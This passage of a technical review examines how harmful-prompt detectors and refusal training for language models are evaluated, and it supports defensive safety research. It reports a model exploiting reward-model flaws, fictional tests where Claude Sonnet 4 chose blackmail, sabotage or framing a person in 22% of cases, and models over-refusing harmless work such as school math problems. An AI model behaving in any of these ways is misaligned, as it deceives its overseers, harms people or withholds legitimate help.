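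The results on harmful requests were much more mixed. The table shows AUROCs, and its last column gives the best result from any guard model or commercial moderation service in the comparison.

| Test set | T3, one-class SVM | T3, Gaussian mixture | DuoGuard | Best guard model or service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| BeaverTails | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
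| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| XSTest | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

T3 won on two of the six sets and lost on four. On XSTest, the one-class SVM version was only slightly better than guessing.

### A misleading error rate

Ganguly and colleagues also emphasize the false positive rate at 95% recall, which they define as the share of safe prompts a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the harmful ones. On OffensEval, one of the toxicity sets, they report rates of 2.0% for T3, 51.7% for Perspective API and 75.2% for DuoGuard.

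However, the numbers seem instead to measure the share of harmful prompts that get through when the threshold lets 95% of safe prompts pass. In one test with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, the reported rate of 4.35% matches 2 out of 46, but no whole number out of 250. In another with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, T3's rates of 22.17% and 25.17% match 133 and 151 out of 600, but no whole numbers out of 1,500. If this reading is right, all the detectors in these comparisons wrongly flagged about 5% of safe prompts, and T3's advantage was that it missed fewer harmful ones, not the fortyfold reduction in false alarms that the paper advertises.

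On either reading, the measure is unfair to guard models that give only a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose a guard model catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. Because it has only two possible scores, it can reach 95% recall only by flagging everything, which makes its false positive rate 100%. Similarly, a model that wrongly flags 7% of safe prompts can let 95% of them pass only by letting everything pass.

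Llama Guard 3 had this problem in the main comparison. Ganguly and colleagues converted its verdicts into fixed scores, such as 0.9 for "safe" and 0.1 for "unsafe", and its error rate was 100% on all 12 test sets. They also tried a continuous score computed from the probabilities the model gave to "safe" and "unsafe". On HarmBench, this reduced the error rate to 36%, compared with 58.5% for the better T3 version.

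The test setup also helped T3, because its recall and coverage features depend on the other prompts being tested. In a benchmark, many of those prompts are harmful and resemble each other, so the ball around a harmful prompt is probably small and contains no safe reference prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues removed these two features, T3's error rate on four test sets rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. A company that checks prompts one at a time, in mostly harmless traffic, would probably see error rates closer to the second range.

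### Rare style and ordinary words

The toxicity sets consist mostly of online comments and social media posts. An insult full of slurs and hashtags differs from a typical instruction to an assistant in almost every way, so it is easy to recognize as unusual. BeaverTails and XSTest contain harmful questions in plain English. A text encoder represents these questions according to their subject and style, but a single word or the purpose behind a request can make it forbidden.

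*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the example of a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A shoplifter could ask nearly the same question. A detector that has learned only what questions usually look like has no good basis for distinguishing the two.

The assumption that harmful text looks unusual can fail badly. Ganguly and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance directly to the output of a text encoder and got an AUROC of 0.25 on BeaverTails and 0.23 on XSTest, so a random harmful prompt looked more typical than a random safe one about three times out of four. This may be because real instructions vary widely, from recipe ideas to pages of pasted code, while the harmful questions in these benchmarks tend to be short and plain.

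Ganguly and colleagues also tried to separate the preferred and rejected answers in hh-rlhf, a dataset of human judgments about chatbot replies. No method they tested did significantly better than chance. Paired answers were often nearly identical, and the preferred ones, which were supposed to be safe, contained a lot of profanity. They conclude that safe examples must be chosen carefully. Their appendix nevertheless lists hh-rlhf as one of the sources of T3's safe training data.

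T3 did better on HILL, a jailbreak method that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions. T3 separated these requests from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. This is some evidence that innocent wording doesn't always defeat a one-class detector, but the test included only 46 attacks.

Even a few examples of violations can help with plainly worded requests. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, used two safe and two unsafe reference prompts. For each prompt, they calculated how a chat model's parameters would have to change to make "Sure" a more likely reply, then checked whether the changes more closely resembled those for the safe references or the unsafe ones. On XSTest, their method caught 92.5% of the unsafe prompts, and 88.9% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. But the chat model,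 Llama 2, had already had extensive safety training, so the method relied on far more than two violations.

### When safe and harmful examples come from different sources

In the main T3 experiments, the safe test prompts come from collections like Alpaca and the harmful ones come from separate benchmarks. A detector that only recognized which dataset each prompt came from would get a perfect AUROC. The HILL test has the same weakness, since all its safe prompts come from Dolly.

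The theory behind T3 doesn't remove this problem. Ganguly and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the average coverage feature is lower whenever the tested prompts have a different distribution from the safe reference prompts. The result therefore also applies to harmless social media posts.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that datasets were easy to tell apart in every internal representation tested. It also examines a classifier that separates malicious from harmless prompts by weighting a language model's internal features. About 9.2% of the weight vector's length lay in the directions that identify datasets, compared with 0.4% for random directions. This overlap is modest and doesn't prove that the classifier relied on which dataset a prompt came from, but it is much larger than chance would produce.

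Detectors trained on violations can have the same problem. For example, the classifier in *SafeThinker* (2026) was trained on 6,000 harmless examples from Dolly and OpenAssistant and 4,950 harmful ones from a different collection. The problem is a greater concern for one-class detectors because they respond to any difference from their training data, whereas a classifier trained on varied examples of both kinds may learn which differences matter.

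Two of the additional experiments in *Trust The Typical* could have served as checks. One uses WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labeled harmful or harmless. On the human-labeled part, T3's AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the guard model PolyGuard and 0.74 for DuoGuard. But the original problem remains, because the safe prompts again came from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant instead of WildGuardMix itself. The researchers also introduced a new problem by counting every adversarial prompt as harmful, even if its label was "harmless". This scoring penalizes a guard model for correctly letting through a harmless prompt written like a jailbreak, and rewards a detector for flagging its odd style.

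The over-refusal test uses OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that tend to make models refuse. The safe and toxic prompts both come from this benchmark, which makes the comparison more convincing. T3's one-class SVM version scored 0.934, about the same as DuoGuard's 0.931. But Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 for this test on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts, while the guard models had no such training.

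The result therefore suggests that borderline permitted examples, which developers also use to train chatbots, can make a one-class detector much more discriminating. It doesn't show that a detector trained on general instructions avoids over-refusal. Using borderline examples also requires someone to work out where the border is, which is much of the work that one-class detection was meant to avoid.

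Test sets can be built to control for the source. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) started with ordinary Alpaca instructions and used an AI model to replace one or two words or phrases with violent or criminal-sounding ones, without changing the request. A second model checked that each new version was still harmless and sounded more alarming, which left 236 prompts. If a detector flags the new versions more often than the originals, the wording must be responsible. For toxic posts, a simpler option is to replace the Alpaca prompts in the safe half of the test with posts labeled as harmless, which several of the original collections include.

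### Looking for unusual activity inside a model

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (September 2026), Chen, Kur and colleagues apply one-class detection to a language model's internal activity. They record this activity at the end of the model's own answer, then use a network called a *sparse autoencoder* to convert it into a longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero. For some of their models, about 4,000 numbers become 16,384 features, with only about 100 active at a time. Similar inputs activate mostly the same features, so the detector can ignore most of the list.

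Their simpler method has three steps:

1. Sort the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters.
2. Keep only the features that are active most often in the safe data, between 25 and 400 of them.
3. Score a new example by adding up how much each of these features differs from the center of the nearest cluster.

The safe data, about 206,000 examples, includes the harmless parts of BeaverTails and ToxiGen (a set of hateful and neutral statements) and the model's correct refusals of HarmBench attacks. The violations come from the same three benchmarks, so an example's source is less of a clue to whether it is a violation than in the T3 experiments. But the detector also gets information about the model's answer, including whether the model refused, so the scores aren't comparable with T3's.

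On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the simpler one-class method had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94, and a linear classifier trained on labeled violations had 0.97 to 0.99. The difference was clearer at a false positive rate of 5%, where the one-class method caught 26% to 68% of violations and the supervised classifier caught 90% to 96%. The Mahalanobis distance did nearly as well as the new method, with an average AUROC of 0.893 against 0.904. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, no one-class method reached 0.80. Chen and colleagues also selected each method's settings by AUROC, which requires labeled violations, so even the one-class results depend partly on them.

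The more serious problem was false alarms on unfamiliar harmless examples, namely sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help from hh-rlhf. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the familiar safe examples, the simpler method flagged between 12% and 92% of the unfamiliar ones, depending on the model. A company that added a new feature to its chatbot might find that the detector blocked most of its users.

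Chen and colleagues found a remedy that uses a small number of labels. Violations and unfamiliar harmless examples were concentrated in different clusters, so they adjusted the score separately in each cluster c:

new score = a_c × old score + b_c.

They fitted a_c and b_c to 1% of the violations, 1% of the unfamiliar harmless examples, and half of the held-out safe examples. When the test included the unfamiliar examples, the AUROC rose from 0.27–0.75 to 0.96–0.99, and the share of unfamiliar examples flagged fell to at most 4.1%. A more elaborate version of their method slightly outperformed the supervised classifier on all six models.

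One percent here is about 3,100 labeled violations. With only about ten examples of each kind, the simpler method's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.89. The test violations also came from the same benchmarks as the labeled ones, so the adjustment might help less with new kinds of attack, which were the original reason for avoiding labels. Other researchers have combined guard models with detectors of unfamiliar input for this reason. Chen and colleagues advise against replacing supervised detectors with one-class ones. They warn that operators annoyed by false alarms may loosen the threshold and let more real violations through.

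### Restricting a model to one subject

A chatbot for health questions doesn't need to discuss tax fraud, or most other things. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use this to get a mathematical guarantee. They train a small "guide" model, G, only on text about the permitted subject. A general model, L, then proposes an answer y to the prompt x. If the answer has N tokens, the system accepts it only when

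L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where k determines how strict the check is. If the answer fails, L tries again, up to T times in total, and then the system declines to answer.

For any prompt x, the probability that the system gives a particular answer y is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). In a single attempt, the system gives y only if L generates it, which has probability L(y | x), and if y passes the check, which requires that probability to be no more than 2^(kN) × G(y). Making T attempts multiplies the chance by at most T. The guide G never receives the prompt, so a jailbreak can't change the probability G assigns to y.

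Suppose k = 3, T = 1 and answers are 20 tokens long. If the guide assigns an on-topic answer an average probability of 1/4 per token, then G(y) is 2⁻⁴⁰ and the limit is 2²⁰, which doesn't restrict the answer because it is more than 1. If the guide assigns an off-topic answer an average probability of 1/32 per token, then G(y) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the limit is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

Emde and colleagues tested this on medical questions with Llama 3 8B and a guide less than a fortieth of its size. The off-topic answers in their test set were about subjects such as geography. To cap the probability of each at one in 100,000, the system had to reject 15% of the correct medical answers. Its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a cap of one in ten billion, the score fell to 47.7%.

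The guarantee limits the chance of each off-topic answer separately. Because there are so many possible off-topic answers, the chance of getting any of them at all could be much higher than that limit. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate this total chance. They also need a sample of off-topic answers to set k, although they don't train the guide on them.

The guide doesn't receive the question, so it can also accept an answer that would be on topic only in a different context. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer to a question about filing tax reports, but not to one about how often to shower. A small guide may also fail to distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings, such as a recommendation to take two drugs together and a warning against it.

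Compliance data can be enough when the rule is to stay within a narrow subject. Ganguly and colleagues report that nearly all methods, including some that had failed on harmful prompts, did extremely well at separating math problems from text about philosophy, literature or cooking. If a tutoring program may discuss only math, anything outside math is forbidden by definition, so unusual text and forbidden text are almost the same. The developer can also collect examples of most of what is permitted, and a student whose odd but legitimate question is rejected can usually rephrase it.

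Training a detector only on acceptable text is not enough when the prohibition concerns a subject the system is allowed to discuss. A bank's chatbot may discuss account balances, but it must never give one customer's balance to another. The forbidden answer looks exactly like the permitted ones and is wrong only because of who is asking.

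## Training language models to refuse

A bank can also train the chatbot itself not to reveal one customer's balance to another. A detector only has to recognize a forbidden answer, but the chatbot has to write a different one, and its training data may not specify what that answer should be.

### Four training signals

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot for her neighbor's balance. Before any safety training, 90% of the chatbot's responses give a range that contains the balance, 6% refuse, 3% explain joint accounts, and 1% state the exact balance. Giving the range and giving the exact balance both break the rule.

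Developers have four main signals to train on. Let π₀ be a frozen copy of the model from before training.

- To imitate refusals, they minimize −log π(refusal | x).
- To make the model prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, they can use DPO and minimize −log σ(β log[π(refusal | x) / π₀(refusal | x)] − β log[π(harmful | x) / π₀(harmful | x)]). The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy.
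- To only push harmful answers away, they minimize +log π(harmful | x).
- To imitate ordinary helpful answers, they minimize −log π(helpful | x′), where x′ is an ordinary request.

The table shows what one training step does to the four answers in a simplified model, which gives each answer its own score and converts the scores into probabilities. The step size is the same in each column, and the DPO column omits DPO's weighting factors. All numbers are percentages.

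| Answer | Before | Imitate the refusal | Prefer the refusal to the exact balance | Push the exact balance away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 90 | 65.5 | 82.1 | 95.7 |
| Refusal | 6 | 27.5 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Joint accounts | 3 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Exact balance | 1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Training the model to imitate the refusal takes probability mainly from the answer that was most likely before training. The exact balance becomes a little more likely at first, because it doesn't appear in the training data. With more training steps, the refusal takes nearly all the probability, and all the other answers become rare.

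DPO changes only the scores of the two answers in the pair. The other answers keep their ratio of 30 to 1 and lose probability only because the total has to stay at 100%. The chatbot therefore still gives the range most of the time, and the developer would need another pair to discourage that.

Training against the exact balance makes that answer rarer, but it also more than halves the chance of a refusal, even though the data contained no refusals. The lost probability goes to the answer that was already most likely, as in the earlier example with partial instructions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the "squeezing effect", and *PRISM* (2026) derives a similar rule for single tokens, in which the scores of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities.

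Ordinary helpful answers have no column because they respond to a different request, and in the simplified model, training on them would change nothing here. In a real model, all answers depend on the same parameters, so training on one request can affect any other. Developers usually add ordinary answers to keep the model helpful, but these can have side effects too. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning sets that weaken a model's safety even though a content audit flagged none of the selected examples as harmful.

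### Why pushing away can wreck a model

The squeezing effect gets worse with repetition. Each training step raises the probability of whatever response is already most likely, whether that is a refusal, a slightly different violation or a meaningless phrase. Harmful answers are also mostly ordinary words, and training lowers the probability of those words too. A model trained against thousands of harmful answers for long enough can lose the ability to write normal sentences.

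Because the loss has no lower bound, training also keeps lowering the probability of answers the model has almost stopped giving. *RIFT* (2026) instead uses a penalty that is linear in each token's probability. Reducing a token's probability from 10% to 1% then lowers the penalty ten times as much as reducing it from 1% to 0.1%, whereas log π treats the two reductions alike. This makes training more stable by limiting the pressure on unlikely tokens.

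Researchers can also add an *anchor*, an extra term that rewards the model for keeping some of its existing behavior.

### The model's own answers as an anchor

Preference data pairs each bad answer with a better one, but the better answer isn't necessarily good. In *Negative-Prompt-Driven Alignment for Generative Language Model*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) scored the pairs in hh-rlhf with a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings. The scores of the chosen and rejected answers differed by more than one point in only about 25% of pairs, and by more than five points in fewer than 0.5%. In their example about vampire movies, neither answer breaks any rule.

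Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, found that some preferred answers were toxic, so a model that imitates them learns to be harmful. They proposed keeping only the human labels on harmful answers, in a method called *Distributional Dispreference Optimization*, or D²O. For each harmful answer y⁻, the model writes K answers of its own, y₁ to y_K, to the same request. The loss is

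−log σ( (β/K) × Σ log[π(yᵢ | x) / π₀(yᵢ | x)] − α log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

This is DPO with an average over the model's own answers in place of one preferred answer. The model has to keep its own answers likely while making the harmful one less likely, so probability can move from the harmful answer to the model's own. With K = 11, as in the main experiment, one bad answer among the model's own has only a small effect.

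Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 requests from PKU-SafeRLHF. A reward model scored how harmful the answers were, with lower scores meaning less harm. GPT-4 also compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Alpaca.

| Training | Harmfulness | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | – |
| Push harmful answers away | 1.21 | 20.1% |
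| Imitate preferred answers | −0.35 | 35.1% |
| DPO, one pair per request | −1.02 | 32.4% |
| DPO, full dataset | −3.16 | 40.2% |
| D²O | −4.27 | 61.8% |

D²O did best, even though DPO on the full dataset used 23 times as many human labels. Helpfulness fell by about the same amount with both methods. When Duan and colleagues used the same answers in ordinary DPO pairs instead of averaging them, harmfulness was −2.97, so the averaging helped too.

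The D²O paper describes the push-away result as "catastrophic unlearning", but its results don't really support that. Harmfulness barely changed, and the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 38.6% before and after. The training seems to have done very little. Removing the model's own answers from D²O is a better test of the anchor. This raised harmfulness from −4.27 to −0.91 and slightly reduced helpfulness.

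In the most revealing experiment, Duan and colleagues removed the instructions, including moral ones, that they had given the model for writing its own answers. D²O then reached a harmfulness of 1.09, hardly better than the original model. The anchor works because the instructed answers are mostly compliant. D²O therefore does use compliance examples, but the model writes them and nobody has to label them. This depends on a model that already behaves fairly well when asked to.

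Better compliance examples made the model more helpful but only slightly less harmful. When Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick higher-quality answers for the model Phi-3-mini, its helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78, and its harmfulness score fell from −15.13 to −15.35.

The model's own answers can also serve as the bad half of a pair. In *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) observed that good answers to a request are usually alike, while bad ones vary. For example, good answers to a request for swear words are all refusals, but a bad answer could contain any swear word. So they took one good answer per request, had the model write dozens more, and used those least similar to the good one as negatives. On hh-rlhf, the resulting model's win rate was 82.3% with one negative per request and 85.5% with 16, compared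 with 80.7% for DPO on the human-labeled pairs.

The method assumes that an answer unlike the good one is bad. That is plausible for an answer full of swear words, but if the good answer is a one-line refusal, a polite explanation of why the chatbot won't help could also look very different and be wrongly treated as bad. Nobody checked whether the negative examples broke a rule, so the result is mainly about answer quality.

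### Accepted answers, rejected answers or both

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, wrote a single objective that works with either kind of example. Their method, PMPO, maximizes

α × average log π(accepted) − (1 − α) × average log π(rejected) − β × KL(π₀ ‖ π).

Training is plain imitation when α = 1 and β = 0, and the model learns only from rejected answers when α = 0. The KL term keeps the model close to the frozen copy, and it becomes large when the model assigns low probability to an answer that the frozen copy gives often.

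The formula comes from the idea that a model that gives only good answers can be described as the old model with its bad answers deleted and the remaining ones scaled up equally. Deleting the exact-balance answer from the bank's chatbot would leave the range at 90.9%, the refusal at 6.1% and the joint-account answer at 3.0%. The refusal would gain a little, whereas plain pushing away more than halved it. But the chatbot would still usually give the range, because nobody rejected it. An anchor prevents the collapse but doesn't steer the model toward a compliant replacement.

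In the exact derivation, the weight β on the KL term is one divided by the share of answers that are bad. If half are bad, β is 2, the value Abdolmaleki and colleagues used when half of all samples were rejected and they trained only on those. In simulated control tasks, they confirmed that the model could learn from rejected actions alone if β was above about 1, and that training could quickly collapse without the KL term. Learning from accepted actions worked at every β they tried.

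Abdolmaleki and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to stack objects from 140,000 recorded episodes, many of them poor. A network estimated which actions in the first 40,000 episodes were better than average (accepted) and which were worse (rejected). The arm earned a reward of 24 by imitating everything, 27 by imitating only the accepted actions, 77 by imitating everything while being pushed away from the rejected actions, and 93 by using all three signals. The researchers say they built the dataset to make this effect strong. The result still resembles the forklift case, where unlabeled trips contain many violations and a set of marked violations helps the learner ignore them.

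The language experiment used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 500,000 prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. The top two counted as accepted and the other two as rejected. Gemma learned faster from both kinds of answers together than from either alone, but it also learned to exploit flaws in the reward model soonest. Partway through training, GPT-4 started to rate its answers worse even though the reward was still high. Adding negative examples can therefore also help a model learn the wrong rule faster if the labels come from an imperfect grader.

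More recent work has combined these signals with violations by the model being trained. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) first removed the safety training from four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. An automated attacker then searched for requests that drew harmful answers. The model being trained wrote several answers to each request, and two other models scored them for safety and helpfulness. Pairs of answers with different scores became preference data, in batches of about 1,000.

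This method improved safety by 17.1% on a collection of attack prompts and by 12.3% on a larger benchmark, compared with the same training algorithm on about 70,000 human-labeled pairs, while using as little as one-eleventh of the data. One likely reason is that the model would actually have given the rejected answers, so training on them forbids something it would otherwise do. Many examples in a fixed dataset show violations that a particular model wouldn't commit anyway. But the new data also differed in who labeled it and how hard the requests were, so the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

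### What wrong exam answers can teach

None of these studies measured how much one extra negative example is worth compared with one extra positive one. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) designed an experiment to measure this in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*

They used grade-school science questions such as "What can a flower become?", with the options of a fruit, a leaf, a stem and a branch. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B to imitate correct answers and another to imitate wrong ones. At test time, each option's score was

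log π⁺(option | question) − log π⁻(option | question),

where π⁺ is the copy trained on correct answers and π⁻ is the copy trained on wrong ones. The combined model picks the option with the highest score. Both copies learn by plain imitation, so neither can suffer the collapse that comes from pushing answers away.

The original model answered 60.0% of the test questions correctly. Imitating all 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66.3%, and each doubling of their number added less than one percentage point on average. Also training the other copy on an equal number of wrong answers raised the score to 81.2%. Most of that gain came when the number of wrong answers increased from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points with only eight more training updates. The curve of scores looked similar when Hamdan and Yuret replaced π⁺, the copy trained on correct answers, with the original model, so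 the correct answers were hardly necessary.

They also varied the type of wrong answer. Plausible ones helped most, such as "salt water" when the question was which substance is a compound. Wrong answers from other science questions helped less. Completely unrelated text, such as "is playing the piano", helped least but still brought the score to about 70%.

The copy trained on wrong answers came to assign much higher probability to plausible wrong answers and lower probability to correct ones, even though its fine-tuning included no correct answers. The copy trained on correct answers hardly reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already knew the science and that the wrong answers helped bring it out. That seems right, since 128 wrong answers about topics like flowers and salt can't contain much science.

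Part of the gain may come from correcting for word frequency. A model gives some options a high probability simply because they use common words, and subtracting a second model's score cancels much of that advantage. This could explain why even text about playing the piano helped, but not the further gain from plausible errors.

There are several reasons to doubt that a prohibition would be as easy to learn:

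- The model only had to choose among listed options. A chatbot has to write an answer, and lowering the score of a bad one doesn't produce a good one. Hamdan and Yuret say that their combined model can't easily generate text.
- Nature determines whether salt water is a compound, and the answer appears in many books. A company determines what its chatbot may reveal, so the model may have no hidden knowledge for the negative examples to bring out.
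- A wrong exam answer is wrong whoever asks. A bank balance is a correct answer for one customer and a violation for another.

The finding about plausible errors seems more likely to carry over. The bank's developers would probably gain more from labeling the range as a violation than from labeling an insult, because the model is unlikely to confuse an insult with a permitted answer.

A similar two-model design has worked in safety research for a different purpose. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) compares a model fine-tuned on unsafe answers with a safe model to locate harmful tokens in other training data. Attacks on the protected model succeeded 14.3% of the time with 2,500 unsafe answers, 14.5% with 1,000, 15.1% with 500, and 19.8% with 250. A few hundred violations were enough here too, but they only had to teach a second model to recognize harm,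 rather than teach the chatbot what to write.

### Over-refusal and how to repair it

When a model is trained to imitate refusals, the dataset specifies which responses should become more likely. In 2023, Federico Bianchi and colleagues reported that adding only a few hundred refusal examples to ordinary fine-tuning data made Llama models substantially safer. When they added too many, the models began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

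A controlled experiment from 2026 shows how large this side effect can be. *Safety for Whom?* trained Qwen3-8B on refusals of about 40,000 requests for political manipulation, aiming for a model that would still answer ordinary questions about politics. Refusals of manipulative requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and the rate of unsafe answers on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.14%. But refusals of the harmless prompts in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. Much of the apparent gain in general safety may therefore come from the model refusing almost anything that sounds alarming.

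Ordinary helpful answers don't always fix this. Xue and colleagues, whose refusal-trained model rejected questions about opening a filing cabinet, compared two sets of permitted examples. One was Alpaca, with about 22,000 general instructions. The other had 248 examples, made by removing the harmful part of each forbidden training request. The table shows the results for the uncensored Llama 3 model, in percent.

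| Test | Before training | Refusals and Alpaca | Refusals and 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: everyday requests | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Refused: school math problems | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Refused: database queries | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Refused: harmless but alarming | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Not refused: harmful requests | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

A model that refuses 96% of school math problems is of little use. Training on 248 matched examples nearly eliminated these refusals, while 22,000 general instructions had not. The matched examples share their subjects and phrasing with the forbidden requests, so the model can't use those features to decide when to refuse, and the main difference left is the harmful part of the request. With general instructions from Alpaca, the model can instead learn to refuse anything that resembles the safety data more than Alpaca.

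After the repair, the model still refused most harmless requests that sounded alarming, and it complied with harmful requests more often. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by looking for phrases like "Sorry, I cannot", so a harmful answer that began with an apology would count as a refusal. The Alpaca result was much less extreme in Qwen2.5, which refused 30.4% of the math problems, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

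Matched pairs can also make the boundary more precise within one subject. *Safety for Whom?* tested a political model on 1,539 pairs, each with a manipulative request and a harmless one on the same topic. The model wrongly refused 32.9% of the harmless requests when trained without similar pairs and 4.2% when trained with them. Refusals of the manipulative requests also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model trained with pairs therefore answered 443 more harmless requests and 64 more manipulative ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm, and it would be a terrible one for nerve agents. The paper notes that the compared datasets weren't perfectly matched in other respects.

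Refusals on XSTest also fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when the researchers replaced helpful answers from an outside source with answers that Qwen3-8B had written itself. A model that imitates its own answers has to change less. For harmless requests, they also used an anchor much like PMPO's, which keeps the model's probabilities close to those of a frozen copy.

Training a model on its own answers can leave out the requests it handles worst. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* had an 8-billion-parameter model answer each harmless request that resembled a harmful one four times, and kept the request if at least one answer wasn't a refusal. The model refused 17.5% of the time overall. If its refusals were spread evenly across requests, only about one request in a thousand would have dropped out, but 9% did. The model must refuse some harmless requests almost every time, so the data lacks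 helpful examples for the requests where the model most needs them.

The same problem affects refusals. Qwen3-8B failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 19.9% of the political requests on a single attempt, even when instructed to refuse. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.2%.

### Training from written rules

Examples leave the model to guess the rule behind them, but developers usually have the rule in writing. OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models with a method called *deliberative alignment*, which uses the text of the rule to produce compliance examples. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the main steps:

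1. Add the written policy to a request and instruct a reasoning model to consult it.
2. Record the model's reasoning and its answer.
3. Have another model that can see the policy remove the unsafe answers.
4. Train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone.

The model first learns to imitate compliant answers, each with an explanation of how the policy applies. Then, during reinforcement learning, it tries its own answers and receives a reward.

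The model still had to decide whether to comply or refuse, mainly by judging the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues describe two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material at a distance. o3 answered in full when the wording sounded like an engineering exercise and refused when it sounded suspicious, though the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

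For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to *safe-completion* training, which focuses on the answer. A grader gives each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. An answer can also count as helpful if it explains a refusal well or suggests a safe alternative.

Suppose a full set of dangerous instructions scores h = 1 and s = 0, a curt refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general explanation without the dangerous details scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. The model learns to avoid giving the dangerous instructions and also learns what to write instead, which training it only to move away from violations would not teach. The negative examples are the model's own attempts, so they show violations it is currently inclined to commit.

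A weakness of multiplying h by s is that an answer with a mild violation can score higher than a compliant one if it is helpful enough. For example, an answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8 scores 0.72, more than the fully compliant explanation.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches in two models that differed only in their safety training. On 2,000 real prompts about illicit behavior, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, and its share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower. On malicious requests about illicit behavior, however, automated grading found slightly more violations in the safe-completion model's answers. Yuan and colleagues think these were mostly minor, and we would expect more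 minor violations from a reward that tolerates them.

The difference was larger between o3 and GPT-5, although those models differ in many other ways. On prompts about dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

Anthropic also trains its Claude models on a written document it calls a constitution. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a new version in January 2026 moved away from a simple list of rules and toward teaching the model how to think. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) suggests why that might help. It studied fictional tests in which a model working on its own could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

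The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant always behaved properly, but the rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers under instructions to take ethics and openness seriously, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant also behaved properly in these answers, but it more often explained why it was rejecting the bad option. Training on this data reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much reduced it to about 1%.

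In many of the original examples, the assistant ignored the chance to misbehave, so imitating it didn't teach a model whether there was a rule against misbehaving. The new employee whose colleagues never send records outside the firm has a similar problem. Explaining why the assistant won't blackmail an engineer teaches the model that blackmail is forbidden, which is some of the information in a violation example, without showing the violation.

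Kutasov and colleagues got a similar improvement from a much smaller dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Claude then reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without that rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewritten answers may have been better in several ways at once, so this doesn't prove that the explanations alone made the difference.

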